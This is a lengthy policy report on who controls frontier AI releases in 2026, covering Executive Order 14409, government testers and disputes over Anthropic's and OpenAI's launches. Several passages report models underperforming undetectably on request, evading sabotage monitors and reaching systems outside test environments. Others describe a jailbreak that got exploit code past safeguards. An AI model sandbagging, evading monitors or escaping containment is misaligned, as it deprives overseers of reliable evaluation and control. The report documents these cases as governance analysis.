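# Who should hold a veto over frontier AI releases, and what to do when the government's testers and the developer disagree

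## What a release decision is and who takes it now

A release decision is the choice to let more people use an AI model than could use it before. Decisions about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, cause the most argument because these models can help very many people do useful work and can also help a few of them break into computer systems. The company that trains the model (the developer) normally makes this choice separately for its own staff, a few outside partners, paying customers, and sometimes anyone who wants to download and run the model. Anyone who can stop or suspend even one of these steps when others want it to go ahead holds a veto, so an adviser whom the developer can ignore does not have one.

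No US federal statute requires a developer to get permission before releasing a frontier model, but federal officials can still influence the decision. In June 2026, within weeks of a presidential order that described government review as voluntary, they persuaded one developer to narrow a launch and used export controls to force another developer's models out of public use.

### From training to the public

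GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on September 3, 2026, is a convenient model to follow because OpenAI wrote about it at several stages.

Training produces a set of weights, the numbers that make up the finished model. The developer's own staff use the model first, and even this is risky if it can write code and operate computers. In August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical" cyber capability. This level is defined in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules on which capabilities call for which safeguards. A model is Critical if it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks*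 (2026), on the site of Rep. Lieu's office, reports that OpenAI halted some internal activities with the model. OpenAI also set up an alignment check that a model must pass before staff may use it.

OpenAI continued its own tests at the same time. Its *Path to Astra* (2026), dated September 1, concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, the first OpenAI model to do so, and needed stronger safeguards before release. Two days later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra resisted jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards) much better than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and drew about half as many flags for serious misbehavior in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. But Astra was also harder to monitor. It could underperform undetected when testers told it to, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. Somebody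 at OpenAI had to judge whether the gains were enough, because no test score could settle that. On September 9, after the model's release, OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

If the developer agrees to government testing, it takes place after the developer's own tests and before the first outside users get access. Developers often give the government's testers a version with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that the testers can measure the model's capabilities as well as the strength of its safeguards.

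OpenAI then widened outside access to Astra in steps, a practice known as staged release. A limited set of organizations in its Daybreak Access program came first, and paying ChatGPT customers and outside programmers were to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI kept the strongest cyber functions for a small group of trusted testers and added checks during use for everyone else. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that when an action is flagged, ChatGPT may ask the user to review it, while a task sent through the programming interface stops.

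So there is often no single answer to whether a model has been released. Anthropic, for example, sells one model under two names. Claude Fable 5.1 is for general use and has safeguards that keep it from certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards and is only for vetted users. A rule about releasing a model leaves most of the decision open unless it specifies the safeguards and the audience.

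OpenAI's announced rollout of Astra ended with access for customers of its own services. Some developers go further and publish the weights for download, as the Chinese companies Moonshot and Alibaba do with their Kimi and Qwen models.

The last step, releasing the weights, is irreversible because the developer can neither withdraw copies on other people's machines nor watch what users do with them. Until then, the model runs on computers the developer controls, and the developer can tighten safeguards, close accounts or switch the model off. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, withdrew it from public use three days later under a government order, and later restored it. Withdrawing a model does not undo all harm, because an attack that someone has already written with its help will still work.

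The early stages are also reversible, but they can still cause harm. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI have all disclosed cases in which models under test reached systems outside their test environments. A veto that applies only on launch day comes too late to prevent such harm.

### Five powers over a release

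People who argue about "control" of releases often mean different things by it. There are five powers to distinguish, and the quickest way to do so is to ask what happens when the holder says nothing.

| Power | What the holder can do | If the holder stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Advise | Give findings that the developer may ignore | The release goes ahead |
| Delay | Hold the release for a fixed time | The release goes ahead on schedule |
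| Attach conditions | Allow the release only to certain users or with certain safeguards | The release goes ahead without conditions |
| Block | Refuse the release with no end date | It depends on the default rule: at the deadline the model may go out, or it must wait |
| Recall | Withdraw a model that is already out | The model stays available |

If an official can set conditions on a release but cannot stop a developer who ignores them, those conditions are only advice.

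The launch of GPT-5.6 shows how easily the categories blur. On June 26, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had shown the government its plans and the model's capabilities, and that it would begin with a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this bad news and wrote that the company had planned an open launch. According to a July 8 report, the administration had given the "green light" for a broad launch. The government had only advised in law, but in practice it had attached a condition and lifted it twelve days later.

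Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which sets out this sequence, argues that developers now in effect need approval, because they saw the Commerce Department act against Anthropic two weeks before the GPT-5.6 launch. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached much the same view from the same two cases. This reading is plausible, and Altman's words support it. But it rests on an inference about why OpenAI complied, and the Center for American Progress allows that the company may have agreed freely. The Astra delay is weaker evidence, because OpenAI attributed it to its own finding about the model's cyber capability.

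### Who tests and who decides

A tester measures what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold, while a decision-maker makes the binding decision on whether to release it. OpenAI did both for Astra. It wrote the threshold, ran tests against it and decided that the safeguards were sufficient. Governments have so far mainly built up their ability to test.

The main government tester in the United States is CAISI, a unit of the Commerce Department. It began as the AI Safety Institute under a 2023 Biden administration order. In 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick recast it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that he described a place where someone could check whether a model was safe, and added "we're not going to regulate it". In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation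 and Standards for Super Intelligence, after Trump told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", a change that the Commerce Department's *Super Intelligence* page explains. Its tasks include developing evaluation methods with the defense and intelligence agencies and representing American interests against foreign rules that the administration regards as burdensome.

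CAISI evaluates models under agreements with developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed in 2024 and have since updated their terms; Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the agreements allow CAISI to evaluate models before and after release, in classified settings if necessary, with experts from other agencies taking part. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. The evaluations give the government information and lead to "voluntary product improvements" by developers, but the agreements give CAISI no power to block a release.

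CAISI also had no statute of its own to give it that power. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that a House committee advanced a bill to put the center into law only in June 2026. The center receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, and by November it had no permanent leader, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

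That counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), has more money but also depends on developers' consent. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the refusal caused concern inside the British government, but AISI had no authority to insist.

Private evaluators may play a larger part in the future. On September 29, 2026, the heads of six AI companies signed an accord with Trump that calls for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The companies choose all of these testers and overseers, and the accord creates no new legal duty.

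Under Executive Order 14409, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, decides which models count as sensitive enough for special handling. That classification is binding, but it does not determine whether the model is released.

### Executive Order 14409, clause by clause

Trump signed the order on June 2, 2026, and the Federal Register published it as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Most of it concerns defending government and private networks. In section 3, which covers release, Trump gave the secretaries of the Treasury, War and Homeland Security sixty days to set up a review process, with the NSA acting for War and the cybersecurity agency CISA for Homeland Security. The Commerce Department has only a consulting role, and the order does not mention CAISI.

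Clause (a) calls for a classified benchmarking process to measure the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, and for a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director makes this determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser and the head of CISA, among others. Officials share assessments with developers "as appropriate". The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that, because of the secrecy, a developer may not know in advance whether its model qualifies, and nobody outside government can comment on the criteria, though the public can comment on most federal standards. The benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, so a model that gave dangerous help in biology but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify under this clause.

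Clause (b) describes a voluntary framework with three parts.

1. A developer may ask the government whether a model still under development is a covered frontier model. The order does not oblige anyone to ask.
2. A developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". Thirty days is a ceiling, and the period counts back from the first partner release, which may come well before the public one. Confidentiality, security and intellectual-property terms apply. An earlier draft had 90 days, and a still earlier one would have made the review mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.
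3. Developer and government "collaborate" to choose the partners who get early access. The order names the aims (secure innovation and stronger cybersecurity for critical infrastructure) but no criteria for choosing, and it has no procedure for a case in which the two sides want different partners.

The third part drew the sharpest criticism. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that the administration could use it against companies it is in conflict with. Even if the administration acts in good faith, a firm that gets a leading model weeks before its competitors has an advantage over them.

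Section 3 does not cover a disagreement over the model itself. If the government's testers find a serious problem on day 29 and the developer disputes it, clause (b) gives the testers no way to extend the period. Clause (c) rules out reading section 3 as authority for any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The order would therefore not stop the developer from proceeding on day 30.

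Clause (c), however, limits only what officials may build on section 3, and section 5 leaves intact every power that agencies already have under other laws. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued that the administration could not lawfully have created a permit system anyway unless it invoked an existing statute or Congress passed a new one. On June 12, ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used its existing export control powers against Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. A developer could not have relied on clause (c) in court either, because section 5 also provides that the order creates no enforceable rights.

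### The framework of August 2026

The sixty days ended on August 1. Two days later the White House announced that the framework was complete, and on August 4 its staff went through it with selected companies, which agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune (2026). The administration has not published the document, so what follows comes from people who attended or heard about the meetings.

The framework, as described to Axios for *Scoop* (2026), defines a covered frontier model as a closed one (the developer keeps the weights) with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. It does not specify what counts as "state-of-the-art" or a "national security risk". During the 30-day review, the government is to keep the model in a high-security environment, restrict employees' access and log who uses it. Officials from several parts of the administration take part in the review,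 with no single office in charge. The government also asked for models as close as possible to their public form, which makes sense, since test results from an early version may not hold for the one customers get.

This definition does not quite match the order. Clause (a) concerns cyber capability and does not distinguish between open and closed models. The framework's "national security risks" could cover more than cyber, yet it leaves out open models altogether and states explicitly that nothing in it restricts them after release. Publishing a model's weights, the one step that nobody can reverse, therefore falls outside the only federal review designed for releases. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy defended the design in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), arguing that a scheme for voluntary cooperation before release was never going to reach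 Chinese models such as Kimi K3, and that restrictions on their use belong to a separate negotiation. This answers the complaint about Chinese developers but does not explain why an American company that plans to publish weights should skip the review.

In September, another Axios *Scoop* (2026) reported more gaps. People who had seen the final copy said it had no process for public reports of real-world incidents that advanced models cause before release. They also still did not know how a developer should approach the government or who would review its model. One of them summed up the definition of a covered model as the government telling industry "you know what I mean". In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed as unsettled which models the framework covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing them with foreign governments.

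The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted in July, before the framework existed, that a voluntary review misses models if major developers stay out or the criteria are too narrow, and misses risks if it is too short.

### Two ways to get it wrong

A release decision can err by releasing an unsafe model (a wrongful release) or by blocking a safe one (a wrongful block). A stricter standard makes wrongful releases rarer and wrongful blocks more common, unless the tests also improve.

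The harm from a wrongful release falls mostly on people who had no part in the decision. In April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos preview found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. An attacker with the same ability could harm anyone who runs that software and has not yet patched it. The amount of damage depends on the stage of release. When only fifty vetted partners have access, the developer can trace misuse and cut off access. With millions of customers it will notice some of the misuse late, and once the weights are published it can do very little.

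A wrongful block deprives the developer of sales and its customers of a better tool. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that limits on the release and export of American models could also slow innovation at home and help Chinese rivals sell theirs. A block harms security too, because it keeps defensive tools from the same institutions that a wrongful release would expose to attack. Anthropic gave Mythos to selected partners first so that they could strengthen their defenses before others had the same capability. Under section 2 of the executive order, CISA is to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to such tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate.

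The two errors also differ in how easily anyone can discover and correct them. A bad release tends to produce incidents that investigators can trace, but a bad block leaves only flaws that defenders did not find in time, so officials may never learn of their mistake. If they do, they can correct it more easily than a bad release. If the twelve-day limit on GPT-5.6 was a mistake, for example, it delayed OpenAI's customers by twelve days.

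## Three disputes between Washington and AI developers in 2026

Washington intervened twice in June 2026, over Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and over OpenAI's GPT-5.6. By September the White House was also asking both developers to keep new models from AISI until American officials had tested them. Much of the detail on these disputes comes from unnamed officials and people close to the companies, whose accounts conflict on some important points.

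### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Like their 5.1 successors, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are one model with two sets of safeguards. Before Anthropic released them on June 9, several outside groups tried to break Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* lists the US government, AISI and private firms among them, and says that they and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total. None of them found a universal jailbreak, one that opens a wide range of harmful uses. A British minister told the House of Lords that AISI had used its early access to both models to identify risks (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

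American officials apparently knew the launch date. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government several times and that nobody objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). Another person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release (Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*).

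Some officials already distrusted Anthropic. The company had been giving selected partners early access to Mythos since April, through a program called Project Glasswing. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes a dispute over the list of partners. The administration approved 111 organizations, many of them overseas, and Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. They included a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said that it quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. Even so, the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite.

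**The Amazon report.** Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable after its release and found a way past its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), their prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon told Anthropic about the findings. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised them with White House officials during a call on another subject. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did that day. Herrera and Nolan report that Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all frontier models. At least five more companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

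**The order of June 12.** Officials spent hours on Friday morning trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model, one of them told Axios. At 1 p.m., according to a source at Anthropic, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without further details. Anthropic's executives argued that the bypass was simple and that other models could do the same things. At 5:21 p.m. the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access.

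In his letter, Lutnick used an export rule to require Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign national access to either model, whether that person was abroad, in the United States or on Anthropic's own staff. He threatened criminal and civil penalties. The letter did not explicitly order a shutdown, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. A US official told Axios, for *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), that Lutnick had called Amodei that day at Trump's direction. When Amodei called back to say the letter effectively meant taking the models offline, Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

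Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and on an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice to one company that it needs a license. An export control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used the act's power over emerging technologies. Lawyers dispute whether that power covers a model that customers reach only over the internet.

Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which draws on a copy that Bloomberg saw. Reuters, which also saw a copy, reported his fear that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. The two reports are consistent, because he named the users who worried him without saying what the models would help them do. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*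 points out that he cited a rule on military intelligence uses but did not explain which such uses the models made possible. Anthropic found no specific details of the concern in the letter, and it had only verbal evidence of the jailbreak. It could not have worked out from the letter what fix would end the restriction, which was to apply "until further notice".

**The government's account.** The administration blamed Anthropic's conduct at least as much as the model. According to Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, Trump adviser David Sacks wrote that when officials told Amodei about the jailbreak, he said it was not a serious risk and refused to fix it. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions* reports Sacks's claim that officials then imposed the controls "reluctantly".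 He accused the company of putting a consumer product ahead of safety.

*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a Fox Business article, quotes a senior official on Anthropic's "recklessness". Several of the article's sources said the government had told the company to expect Fable's release to be the first test case for the new executive order. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to fix anything, and said the first call included a demand to withdraw the model but no information about the problem.

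Officials also complained that Anthropic had failed to "honor" the executive order, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). If they meant that the company broke a rule, the complaint is weak, because the order's release provisions do not cover what a developer must do when somebody finds a jailbreak after launch. It makes more sense as a complaint about trust. If Amodei did dismiss the warning, officials had reason to doubt that he would act on the next one.

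Suspected Chinese access to Mythos may have been another motive, and Semafor reported it as one. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the White House had not raised Chinese access with the company, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026).

The fullest statement on the record came a month later from Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, the office that runs export controls. According to S&P Global (2026), he told the House Committee on Foreign Affairs that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" and that it rested on an evaluation of the risk of spreading the model. When members asked whether his bureau had done that evaluation, he said that assessment was CAISI's function. He confirmed that no other department had reviewed the order. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary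 license applications, but Kessler said that such letters do not need their formal approval.

His testimony does not settle what the government knew on June 12. The official who described the episode to Axios said the government ran its own tests once it became apparent that the issue needed attention, which could mean before or after the letter. Only about a day passed between Jassy's call and the 90-minute demand. CAISI could have drawn on its earlier work with the models, but that would make it harder to explain why nobody objected before June 9.

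Anthropic tested whether Fable had done anything that other models could not. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, all less capable, could identify the same vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Every model Anthropic tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the demonstration of how to exploit the one flaw. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed no capability unique to Mythos and had only got Fable to do routine defensive work of a kind that its safeguards blocked as a precaution.

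Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but some outsiders agreed. Anthropic shared the Amazon report with Katie Moussouris, head of the security company Luta Security. She read it and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. The researchers had asked the kind of questions that defenders normally ask. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter on June 14 asking the administration to lift the restrictions.

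Officials disputed the facts, telling Fox Business that the workaround had opened the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. An administration official also made an argument to Axios that does not depend on this claim: other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar that Mythos had set. On this view, it matters little that GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws, because bypassing its safeguards would expose less capability. Anthropic's comparison measured what the bypass had produced so far, and an attacker might have been able to widen the bypass.

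But this reasoning would justify blocking a model as strong as Mythos over almost any jailbreak, however minor. Anthropic and many security experts believe that no developer can currently prevent every jailbreak. If officials applied the standard consistently, they would keep all such models off the market until somebody worked out how to do so. The two sides therefore disagreed about the standard as well as the evidence, and neither had a written standard to appeal to. Anthropic has since proposed a scale for rating how severe a jailbreak is.

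**Getting the models back.** Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington by Sunday, June 14. By Tuesday the talks had reached an impasse, according to Herrera and Nolan. Both models were still offline on June 18, when Politico reported that a deal was in preparation. According to press accounts from that week, officials insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass.

The official who spoke to Axios said that Anthropic came to show it had already resolved everything. CAISI and the NSA found its changes inadequate, and the company made more. The National Cyber Director, the White House science office and the Treasury also joined the technical discussions, and agency heads gradually gave their approval.

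On June 26 Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations, including their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. The list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Fable 5, the version with the stronger safeguards, stayed restricted, probably because it was for the general public, whereas officials could inspect a list of a hundred names. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The next day, Wingrove and Metz (2026) noted in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that it was still unclear which steps had satisfied the government.

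Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on June 30. In a post on X, he cited his department's evaluation of the remaining "diversion risks", meaning that the models could end up with the wrong users (quoted in Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to meet its commitments. Fable returned to the public on July 1, nineteen days after the shutdown.

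Anthropic's fix was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that monitors conversations with the main model and blocks dangerous ones. Anthropic trained it on the behavior in Amazon's report, and it blocks that technique in over 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, which affects customers who had nothing to do with the dispute. If officials did begin by demanding safeguards that nobody could bypass, they settled for much less, because a classifier aimed at one known technique may not block others.

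CAISI's opinion of the safeguards is known only secondhand. Anthropic reports that the center's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". The US official told Axios that CAISI had rejected Anthropic's first changes. Both accounts can be true, because safeguards can be very strong overall and still fail to stop a particular technique. But if CAISI thought so highly of even the original safeguards, officials must have kept the models offline because of the known bypass, the power of the model behind it, or their doubts about the company, rather than the safeguards' general quality.

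Anthropic published its own, longer list of commitments. For models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, it will give government partners earlier access to the model and its safeguards, and keep its engineers on hand during the tests. It will notify officials quickly of significant jailbreaks and let them test the fixes. It also promised dedicated teams and computing power for joint research, and help with a voluntary standard for the whole industry. In its first statement after the order, Anthropic had accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases if it used a fair and transparent process set out in statute, which the June settlement did not create.

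### GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month before its launch, and Altman had met White House officials in early June. In late June, two White House offices, one headed by the National Cyber Director and the other responsible for science and technology policy, asked the company to start with a small set of partners that the government had approved. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company in advance to restrict a launch.

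The officials cited security concerns. A source told CNN that both OpenAI and the administration considered the model "on par" with Mythos (Gold, *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*). OpenAI's published results give this some support. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) described the strongest version as competitive with the April preview of Mythos on ExploitBench, which tests the ability to exploit software flaws, while producing about a third as much text. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the model found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but it did not put together a complete working attack on its own, and OpenAI concluded that it fell short of the Critical threshold. OpenAI added that such thresholds cannot capture every way people may use a model or combine it with other tools, and gave this as a reason for a phased release.

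The two sides disagreed about who should get the model first and who should make that choice, but they do not seem to have disagreed much about what it could do. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Readies GPT-5.6 Launch as White House Lifts Restriction Request* cites a Politico report that OpenAI had initially not planned to restrict access at all. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) differs slightly, reporting that the company knew it might have to stagger the launch but did not expect the government to approve each customer or to limit the number to around 20.

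Altman told his staff in a memo on June 25 that the government was approving access "customer by customer", and that OpenAI had told officials clearly that this was "not our preferred long term model". The next day, OpenAI used softer wording in public, describing partners whose participation it had "shared with the government". Altman's memo and the reporting in Axios both suggest that the government could veto each customer, not just that OpenAI told it who they were.

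OpenAI objected in its public post that such a process keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including cyber defenders, and should not become the long-term default. It complied because it considered doing so the strongest path to a broad release within weeks. That explanation makes sense only if OpenAI expected a refusal to delay the release longer.

CAISI ran more tests during the preview, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On July 7 the company announced that all three versions of GPT-5.6 would be generally released on July 9. A source told Axios that the administration had given a "green light", but a White House official objected to that description. "No such permission is required or granted," the official said, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), and decisions on timing and scope "rest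 entirely with the companies". The official cited the June executive order's clause against mandatory licensing.

No official had ordered OpenAI to do anything, but the statement is hard to reconcile with what Kessler told the House committee the same month. Rep. Ami Bera, a California Democrat, asked how the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the path in the order. A developer that hears both statements will probably base its plans on Kessler's.

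Government control over partners continued after the GPT-5.6 preview. According to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, CNBC reported in July that the partner lists for Anthropic's Glasswing and OpenAI's equivalent, Daybreak, would need explicit government approval from then on. A White House official again replied that participation was voluntary and that the government did not "provide approvals for AI releases".

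### The request to keep models from AISI

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on September 1 without testing by AISI. This was the first time the company had left the institute out before a release, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee chairman that Anthropic had said no organization outside the United States had access to the model. That statement doesn't explain the restriction. Anthropic had also limited Mythos 5 to selected American organizations, but AISI still tested that model, as Ticong points out.

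A possible explanation came out three weeks later, when Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard. The White House wanted to review the models and secure American systems before foreign partners received them. A senior US official told Politico, "They're American companies," and said this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* gives these reasons in more detail.

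The official's claim that the policy has been consistent could be true but is doubtful. AISI had tested Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before their release in June, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release on September 3. These cases fit the policy only if American testers had finished with each model before AISI received it. Business Standard described the request as a change of policy.

How the developers responded is also partly inferred. Mint concluded from Mythos 5.1 that Anthropic appeared to have followed the request, but the date of the request is not public, and Anthropic may have made that decision for other reasons. OpenAI gave AISI early access to Astra that same month. OpenAI may have received the request only afterwards, US testing may have been complete, or OpenAI may not have complied.

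On September 22 Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reported that AISI would not get to test the new models, but neither company had confirmed this when the article was published. OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg, and British ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access beyond Mythos 5.1.

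This veto applied to a tester, and the new models went on sale anyway. It still matters for release decisions because a finding is most useful while the developer can change or withhold the model. Since AISI, the better-funded institute, had to wait for its American counterpart, a flaw that American testers missed would have been more likely to reach the public.

The administration had a legitimate concern. If a model can find unknown flaws in American government systems, officials may reasonably want to patch them before another government, even an allied one, has the same tool. That concern supports a short head start, but the reported request had no known time limit.

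AISI had no way to insist on early access. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* quotes a post that the campaigner Ed Newton-Rex wrote after the release, saying that such an institute "has no teeth". British ministers took the matter up with Washington instead. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) cites an October 11 Telegraph report that the Trump administration had reversed its request and that American developers could again give AISI early access.

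The next day Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, announced that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models. He named one, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, although Google was not among the companies in the reported request. Asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan said he was very confident that AISI would be able to test the latest models. But he said that anyone who relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

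### The three cases compared

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 | Request concerning AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester | Before release: Anthropic, the US government, AISI and private firms. Afterwards: Amazon, then CAISI and the NSA | OpenAI, outside testers and CAISI | US government testers first, AISI only after them |
| Decision-maker | Lutnick, at Trump's direction | OpenAI in law; White House offices set the terms in practice | The developers in law, at the request of the National Cyber Director's office |
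| Legal basis | Export Control Reform Act of 2018, through a letter to one company | None; a request | None; a request |
| Written reasons | A letter that named foreign military intelligence users but no test result | None made public; officials cited security concerns | None made public; an unnamed official explained the request to Politico |
| Deadline | 90 minutes for Anthropic to withdraw the models; none for the government to lift the order | None; OpenAI expected a broad release within weeks | None known |
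| Appeal | Anthropic negotiated; another company, Legion Legaltech, sued on June 23 | No formal route; OpenAI objected and negotiated | No formal route; British ministers lobbied Washington |

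## Giving the veto to the developer or to private auditors

A developer can always stop its own release, because no American law requires it to release a model it has trained. This veto protects the public only if somebody inside the company can use it to block a launch the chief executive wants. Private auditors could provide an outside check, and two members of Congress proposed a licensing system for them in July 2026.

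### Who can stop a launch inside the company

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, does the first review. It reads one report on what the model can do and another on its safeguards, assesses the remaining risk and advises whether the model is safe enough to deploy, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. Under the company's *Preparedness Framework*, leadership can approve or reject the group's recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. The committee can also delay a release until the company has resolved its safety concerns, according to OpenAI's (2025) update on its voluntary commitments. Because the delay has no fixed end, the committee can in effect block a release.

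The committee has some independence from Sam Altman. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with the attorney general of Delaware that the committee would belong to the board of the nonprofit foundation and could halt a release. The foundation controls the company and appoints and removes its directors. But the two boards had almost the same members at the time. Altman sat on both, and the only foundation director who did not was the committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter.

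Anthropic's chief executive has a more direct role. Under the 2025 version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, he and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide together whether a model's safeguards are good enough for release, and they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, became the officer in 2024. The trust has no vote on individual releases, but it influences them through the board. Its members, who have no financial stake in Anthropic, gained the power to elect a majority of the directors. In its 2023 description of the trust, Anthropic noted that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change these powers without the trustees' consent.

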